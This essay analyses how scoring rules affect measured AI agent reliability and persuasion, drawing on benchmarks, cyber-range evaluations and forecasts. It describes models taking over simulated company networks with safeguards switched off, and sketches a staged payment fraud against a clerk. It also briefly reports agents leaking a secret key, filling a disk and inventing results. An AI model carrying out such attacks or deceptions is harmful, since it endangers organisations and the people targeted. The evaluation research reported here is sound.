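The choice of scoring rule changes how the models compare. Opus 4.8 finished 58% more tasks than GPT-5.5, but its partial score was only 11% higher. Opus 4.7 finished more tasks than GPT-5.5 but had a slightly lower partial score.

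Neither score determines the other. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints 54.8% of the time, independently, it would finish about one task in 11 million. Opus 4.8 finished one in five, so the checkpoints it passed must have been concentrated in particular tasks.

Partial credit raises agents' scores, but it doesn't always remove the effect of length. In the ten-part example, the partial score stays at 90% however long the job is. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours. On software tasks, average partial credit fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest. On document processing it hardly fell, from 0.74 to 0.71. Strict marking can't explain the fall on software tasks, but the long ones may have had harder parts, or parts that depended more on one another.

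Partial credit distorts scores too. In one of Khanal and colleagues' tasks, an agent earns a quarter of the marks for finding the cause of a bug, even if it never fixes the bug. Partial credit also usually gives a botched part zero, though the mistake may have done harm. One agent in the *OSWorld 2.0* tests published a project's code as asked but leaked a secret access key with it. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk.

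### The dispute over emergent abilities

A few years earlier, the same choice of scoring rule led to a dispute about AI progress. Some researchers had reported *emergent abilities*, which were absent from smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that harsh scoring produced most of these jumps.

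Their argument uses the formula pⁿ. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and the model gets a mark only if all five are right:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

Each row has one fewer wrong digit than the row above, so the model improves steadily. But the share of answers that are exactly right goes from almost zero to more than half, and most of that increase comes in the last row.

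Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The jumps disappeared when they scored the same answers by how far each was from the right one. When they used more test questions, they found that even the small models gave exact answers more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. The researchers acknowledged that errors in different parts of an answer aren't independent, but an approximation that treats them as independent matched the shape of the reported jumps.

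In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that for many tasks, people ultimately want an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thought partial credit for it would be unhelpful and the amount arbitrary. He also gave examples of tasks where performance jumped even under softer measures.

Later work partly supports both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability that a model gave to the right answer, and the jumps remained. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps and leave others. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues never said people shouldn't use harsh measures.

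For agents, I think Wei's point is more important. The traveller from Manchester needs a bed every night, and an average of 95% per booking doesn't guarantee that. Pass-or-fail scoring therefore suits her task, and partial credit would measure something she cares about less. Partial credit makes more sense for someone who plans to finish an expense claim herself, because an agent that has done half of it correctly may have saved her half the work, provided she can tell which half is correct.

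### Persuasion as pass or fail

Persuaders look much weaker under a strict rule that counts only readers who change sides. The reader of the insulation message moved from 45 to 55, which took her from opposing the policy to supporting it. A reader who moved from 20 to 30 would add just as much to the persuasive effect but would still oppose the policy, so a campaign that needs votes would count only the first reader as a success.

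In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The AI had a large advantage, but it still failed to persuade more than half of the people who disagreed. Unlike the persuasive effect, these percentages don't subtract a control group's result, so a few people may have switched for other reasons.

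Suppose an AI persuader has to win over twelve opponents, and a single refusal means failure. If it has a 48% chance with each opponent and they decide independently, its chance of winning over all twelve is about 0.015%, or one in 6,700. This all-or-nothing rule makes the persuader look hopeless, as it does the agent. It also exaggerates the AI's lead over humans, because the AI would win over all twelve about 63 times as often as a human with a 34% success rate.

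If the twelve decide by majority, the AI gets the seven votes it needs about 33% of the time, and the human about 7%. Committee members also influence one another, so unanimity could be far more likely than 0.015%, just as correlated errors can make an agent's success more likely than pⁿ.

Real-world persuasion rarely requires convincing everyone. A party that wins over 48 of every 100 opponents has gained 48 supporters, and failing to persuade the other 52 doesn't undo that gain. Averaging therefore suits a mass campaign, much as pass-or-fail scoring suits a trip, because each matches what counts as success. Averaging would be a poor way to score a lawyer who needs a unanimous jury.

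### At least one success, or every one

Agent scores depend just as much on how researchers count repeated attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the customer-service test mentioned earlier, distinguish two measures:

- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

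pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent with a 30% success rate that makes ten attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@10) and about a 0.0006% chance of succeeding every time (pass^10).

Yao and colleagues associate pass@k with *discovery*. It suits programming problems, where tests can pick out the one working solution from a pile of failures. They introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where a company wants the agent to handle the same request properly every time. In their retail tests, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. (The notation is easy to mix up, and Khanal and colleagues call this 25% "pass@8".)

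Even 25% is much higher than the 2% that the formula gives for a 61% success rate, because the tasks vary in difficulty. Three agents with the same 30% average show how much this matters:

| How the 30% arises | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 60% on half the tasks, never on the rest | 50% | 0.3% |
| Always on 30% of tasks, never on the rest | 30% | 30% |

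In the last row, repeating an attempt neither helps nor hurts. Khanal and colleagues tested whether pass^k equals pᵏ in their own runs and found that the two differed systematically. METR's agents are also closer to the last row than the formula predicts, because their attempts at a given task mostly either all succeeded or all failed. Extra attempts will therefore often help less than the average success rate implies, and a run of successes on one task will be less surprising.

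*SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency on a successor to Yao and colleagues' test by dividing pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate. An agent that always solves the same tenth of the tasks would get a perfect 1, so the ratio needs to be read alongside the success rate.

### Breaking into a simulated network

A cyberattack takes many steps, but an attacker may need to complete them all only once. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, which implies an average of about 18 in the seven failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged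 16 steps and never completed the attack.

Within a run, a mistake the agent doesn't repair can make the whole attempt fail, as in the Manchester trip. An attacker who gets most of the way through the network hasn't taken it over. But repeated attempts can greatly raise the chance of success. If each attempt has a 30% chance, the attacker has a 66% chance of succeeding within three tries and a 97% chance within ten.

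In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which would give it a 94% chance of at least one success in three attempts. The model also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of these rates. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. At the bottom of that range, an attacker making ten attempts would get in only about half the time. The rise from three successes to six could also be chance, although the newer version solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this suggests that it really was better.

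The more serious problem with the 97% is that failure cost the model nothing. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. Suppose that each failed attempt against a real company has some chance of alerting its staff, who then lock the attacker out for good:

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign | Chance of getting in within ten attempts |
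|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

If every failure is fatal, the attacker effectively gets one attempt, and pass@10 is no longer the right measure.

Results from December make the distinction less important for the newest models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short, so neither model needed repeated attempts. More attempts would apparently have done little for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded.

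Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, so they don't establish near-perfect reliability. At that rate, ten successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. The test was also easier than AISI had intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services directly, that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and that no security team was there to respond. It puts the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, or $1,680 for ten runs at that price, so cost is unlikely to stop an attacker from trying again where failed attempts go unpunished.

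### Persuading one person in many stages

Mistakes can compound in persuasion too, when the target has to go along with every one of several stages. Suppose a fraudster wants a company's accounts clerk to send a payment to a new bank account. She has to answer the first email, believe the story, keep the request from her manager, explain away the bank's warning and so on. If there are ten such stages and she goes along with each one 90% of the time, the fraud succeeds about 35% of the time, the same as the ten-part job.

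A false statement doesn't necessarily make a stage fail, because the recipient may never notice it. But if she does, her loss of trust can reduce the chance of success at every later stage. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 95% of people followed an adviser they knew had been right four times, and 61% followed one they knew had been wrong four times. If those rates applied to each of five further requests, people would follow all five 77% of the time with the first adviser and 8% with the second. The experiment used quiz questions, so these figures only illustrate how a loss of trust that seems manageable in one conversation could make a longer campaign fail.

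The fraudster also can't start again with the same clerk. AISI can reset its network after a failed attack, but a clerk who has caught a lie remembers it and may warn her colleagues.

He can, however, try other clerks. If the whole scheme works on only one person in a hundred, trying it on 300 people gives about a 95% chance of at least one success, as long as they don't warn each other. This is pass@k with people in place of attempts, and it explains how a fraud can be profitable even though almost everyone sees through it. Somebody who needs one particular minister or bank manager can't move on to another target.

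The large persuasion experiments provide little evidence about campaigns of this kind. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were volunteers who didn't know their persuaders, and the outcome was an opinion or a donation of up to £1. Many took part in several sessions, but each session within a study concerned a different issue, so no persuader had to build on an earlier conversation. The researchers list repeated conversations as a question for future work, since further contact might sustain or add to an effect that otherwise fades within months. More contact would also give the person more chances to catch the persuader in a mistake.

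## Whether the difference will last

An uncorrected error will always do more damage in an all-or-nothing task than in a persuasive message, because a single one is enough to fail the task. But whether AI systems remain worse at such tasks than at persuasion depends on how many uncorrected errors they make, and that number can fall.

Suppose the agent booking the Manchester trip and the model writing about insulation both start with a 5% error rate, which keeps halving. The table assumes that nobody corrects an error, that each true claim in a twenty-claim message adds half a point, and that each false one adds nothing.

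| Error rate per step or claim | 20-step trip done right | 200-step job done right | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.004% | 9.5 points |
| 2.5% | 60% | 0.6% | 9.8 points |
| 1.25% | 78% | 8% | 9.9 points |
| 0.63% | 88% | 29% | 9.9 points |
| 0.08% | 98% | 86% | 10.0 points |

By the last row, where the error rate has halved six times, the agent almost never books a wrong date, though one would still spoil the trip. The persuasive message never had much to gain from accuracy. But the 200-step job still fails one time in seven, and people tend to give agents longer jobs as they improve. An agent could get better at jobs of every fixed length and still fail about as often at the jobs people give it.

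### METR's latest horizons

METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could say only that its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon on METR's chart at about four hours. GPT-5, released seven months before that evaluation, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's older task suite, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A commenter there considered this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress in which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. If Naam's figure is right, the scenario was only a few months early on this point.

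In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, describes the recent pace as about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have risen together. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. Four months is a reasonable round number for the recent doubling time.

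These estimates have become very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The top of that interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks, METR often has to guess how long those take a person, and the best models now complete nearly all of the suite.

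Some doublings in task length are harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models went from a few minutes to about an hour between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the fast growth since 2024 may come from easy doublings.

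METR's next update, by Kinniment and colleagues, came out on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

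### When even odds become 99%

A traveller who needs the trip to go right would want something closer to a 99% horizon than a 50% one. Suppose an agent completes one-hour tasks half the time today. How long it would take to complete them 99% of the time depends on the assumed curve. For a Weibull curve with shape κ, the number of doublings of the 50% horizon is:

doublings = log₂(ln 0.5 / ln 0.99) / κ = 6.1 / κ

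The table gives the wait at three possible doubling times, for a constant hazard (κ = 1) and two falling ones.

| Assumed curve | 50% horizon needed | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 69 hours | 6.1 | 1.5 years | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 99 hours | 6.6 | 1.6 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1,160 hours | 10.2 | 2.5 years | 3.4 years | 5.9 years |

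These estimates are calculated from assumed curves, and the disputed choice of curve changes the answer by more than a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a 50% horizon of about an hour in February 2025. If the horizon doubles every four months, 99% reliability on one-hour tasks would follow in early 2027 with a constant hazard, and in mid-2028 with the Weibull curve. In the Weibull row, the agent must succeed half the time at tasks that take a human seven months of full-time work, far longer than the 30-hour tasks in METR's older data.

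Every row also assumes that the curve keeps its shape as agents improve. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown in lockstep, which supports this assumption for moderately reliable work. But that is weak evidence about the 99% horizon, where a few odd failures matter much more.

Progress at 99% reliability might come in jumps, because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. An agent that became 99% reliable on two-minute tasks might therefore be nearly as reliable on half-hour ones, so its 99% horizon would double almost four times at once.

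An agent would have to pass 299 independent one-hour tasks in a row before a researcher could be 95% confident that its true success rate on such tasks was at least 99%. METR's January suite had only 228 tasks, of all lengths. Also, if one task in a hundred has a fault that causes correct work to be marked as failed, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

It also matters which tasks make up the last 1%. If an agent always fails the same 1% of trips, a second attempt won't help the travellers who need those trips. Zhao's argument about mixtures doesn't change the table, which uses only the curve across tasks.

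When someone can check the result, repeated attempts are a much quicker way to reach 99%. An agent that succeeds half the time would need seven independent attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success, although METR's agents would gain less because their attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome. Voting on individual steps, as MAKER did, is another way to raise reliability without a better model.

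### Signs that reliability lags

Some researchers doubt that reliability rises as quickly as the horizons suggest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Its measure of reliability covers repeated success, but also whether an agent copes with small changes to a request and whether its confidence matches its results. An agent could therefore improve at the Manchester trip and still score poorly on reliability.

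The evidence from Khanal and colleagues is harder to interpret. The rankings of the ten open models they tested changed as tasks got longer, so results on half-hour tasks were a poor guide to which model to trust with a two-hour task. The stronger models also had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19% of runs. In a meltdown, a model switches from coherent work, even if mistaken, to behaviour such as repeating the same action or inventing results. Khanal and colleagues think this happens more in stronger models because they try more ambitious plans.

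Khanal and colleagues' method of detecting meltdowns can misclassify runs. Their software flags a sudden rise in how varied an agent's last few tool calls are. It could miss an agent stuck repeating one call, and it might flag an agent that had only moved on to a more complicated part of the job. They set the thresholds using runs that people had labelled by hand, which helps, but I wouldn't conclude from the 19% that better models are becoming less stable.

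Giving the models a memory of earlier events in the run made no difference or made things worse for all ten, although one might expect memory to help on long tasks.

### OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's work

OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents had needed at least one human intervention, according to company figures reported in eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

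Those tasks counted as successes, so the help may have been as minor as answering a question. Without it, the agents would have failed some of the tasks but might have recovered on their own in others. The six-month average also includes weaker models from the spring, so it probably understates what the agents could do by September.

OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents succeeded on their own:

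| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and almost tripled on the longer ones. OpenAI warned that some of the increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

The second row covers tasks twice as long as the first. If the hazard were constant and the tasks equally hard, the success rate in the second row would be the square of the rate in the first, or 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates are well above that. As with METR's data, this could mean that some of the work is much easier than the rest. Infobae reports that, without help, agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models.

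The same figures give rough estimates of OpenAI's horizons on real work, if tasks in the two rows typically take three and six hours. The 50% horizon rose from somewhat under an hour to about 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling every four or five months, close to METR's trend. The estimate for the 80% horizon depends on the curve assumed. It rises only from 13 minutes to 17 with a log-logistic curve, but roughly triples, from 3 minutes to 10, with a Weibull curve. These two rows therefore can't show whether agents became reliable as quickly as they became capable.

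Naam has a firmer view. He estimates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes on real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Predictions based on METR's benchmark and a general index of AI capability are 41 times higher for Google, at roughly six hours, and 33 times higher for OpenAI, at roughly nine hours. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

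Some of that gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a full tenfold difference would leave a threefold or fourfold gap. Real assignments also tend to be vaguer and harder to check than benchmark tasks.

Another test of everyday work supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

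Unreliable agents can still be very useful to people who check the work. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Infobae adds that some researchers complained of low-quality output that needed close review. A researcher can discard a bad experiment before it does much harm, but a traveller on the Manchester trip may not discover a wrong date until she arrives at the hotel and has no room.

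### Signs that the gap is closing

Forecasters have tended to underestimate agents' progress recently. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecasts for software were much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November update still showed exponential improvement on tasks that software can check.

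Cyberattack tests show reliability rising quickly too. In April, Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in three of ten attempts. By December, two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run on a harder network, although a misconfigured router made it easier than AISI intended. These results show agents going from occasional to consistent success on long attacks within a year, but they don't measure a growth rate because the networks and models differ.

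The pace could also increase if AI speeds up AI research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI.

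That result warrants caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful before METR published the report, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to verify. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

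### How persuasion grows

Persuasiveness has grown more slowly with scale. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a persuasive effect about 1.6 points larger. If developers used five times as much computing power every year, the effect would grow by about 1.1 points a year. Doubling the 9.4-point effect of an average conversation would take roughly 750,000 times as much computing power.

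In those experiments, the prompt to use facts and evidence made a model 2.3 points more persuasive than the plain prompt did. A tenfold increase in computing power added less, but a developer can make the change to the prompt only once.

The opinion scale also stops at 100. The insulation reader began at 45, so no message could raise her score by more than 55 points, and a reader who starts at 90 can rise by only 10. And many people will keep their position however good the argument is.

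The reader's time is also limited, and a better model could choose its claims more carefully but couldn't make her read much faster. In the 2026 experiments, the AI wrote about 1,760 words in a typical six-turn conversation, which takes a little over seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Doubling the number of claims at the same length per claim would mean nearly 15 minutes of reading, which is longer than the median conversation. If each doubling adds 2.6 points, as the slowed-down AI's results suggested, she would read for about seven more minutes and her opinion would change by a fairly small amount.

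Part of the difference in growth between agents and persuaders comes from the choice of measure. Time horizons have no upper limit, but persuasive effects do. An agent's success rate on one-hour tasks also has a ceiling, and it will flatten as it nears 100%. It would therefore be misleading to conclude that agents improve exponentially while persuaders improve slowly.

### Three predictions

The formula supports the view that compounding is a lasting limit. If errors go unrepaired, LeCun's argument implies that some task is always long enough to make an agent fail. But that would be true even of an agent that could work for a year, so it doesn't help much in predicting what agents will be able to do. A more useful version of the argument is that the remaining errors will be increasingly hard to remove. If so, horizons should double more slowly, and the 80% and 99% horizons should fall further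 behind the 50% one. Naam's figures from real work fit this prediction, but METR's benchmark results so far don't.

The opposite view is that the disadvantage will fade as agents make fewer errors and fix more of them. If so, success on any fixed task, such as the twenty-action trip, will approach 100%, and 80% horizons will grow as fast as 50% horizons. Progress should come first where an agent can test its work and undo mistakes. I expect the disadvantage to fade for software and most travel bookings, but I'm much less confident about long tasks where nobody can tell whether a step was right until months later.

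A third possibility is that checkable work overtakes persuasion, reversing the order in Altman's prediction. Software can mark millions of attempts at a programming problem, but finding out whether a message changed someone's mind takes a person's time, and finding out whether the change lasted takes months. AI may also have less room to surpass humans at persuasion, because winning people over has probably helped humans survive and have children for a very long time, while mathematics and programming are recent. On this view, AI's persuasive effects should level off not far above those of the best human persuaders, while agents come to complete checkable projects that take people weeks.

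The 2026 experiments count against the strongest form of this view, because AI had already beaten elite debaters at changing opinions in text conversations. But it led coached debaters by only about four points, and the lead disappeared when the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. AI's performance on checkable work could therefore still overtake its performance at persuasion. Which of the two AI becomes superhuman at first would also depend on what "superhuman" means, since a small lead over experts in a 14-minute chat is a much lower bar than talking almost anyone into almost anything.

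If persuasion came first because it tolerates errors better, its lead should shrink as agents make fewer errors, and shrink fastest on work that agents can check. If the lead comes mainly from writing quickly and at length, fewer errors won't affect it much, although they would make persuasion more effective where an opponent checks the facts, as in court. In either case, more ambitious persuasion would require a reliable agent first. For example, a system that spends months winning over one official has to remember what it promised her and keep its story consistent.
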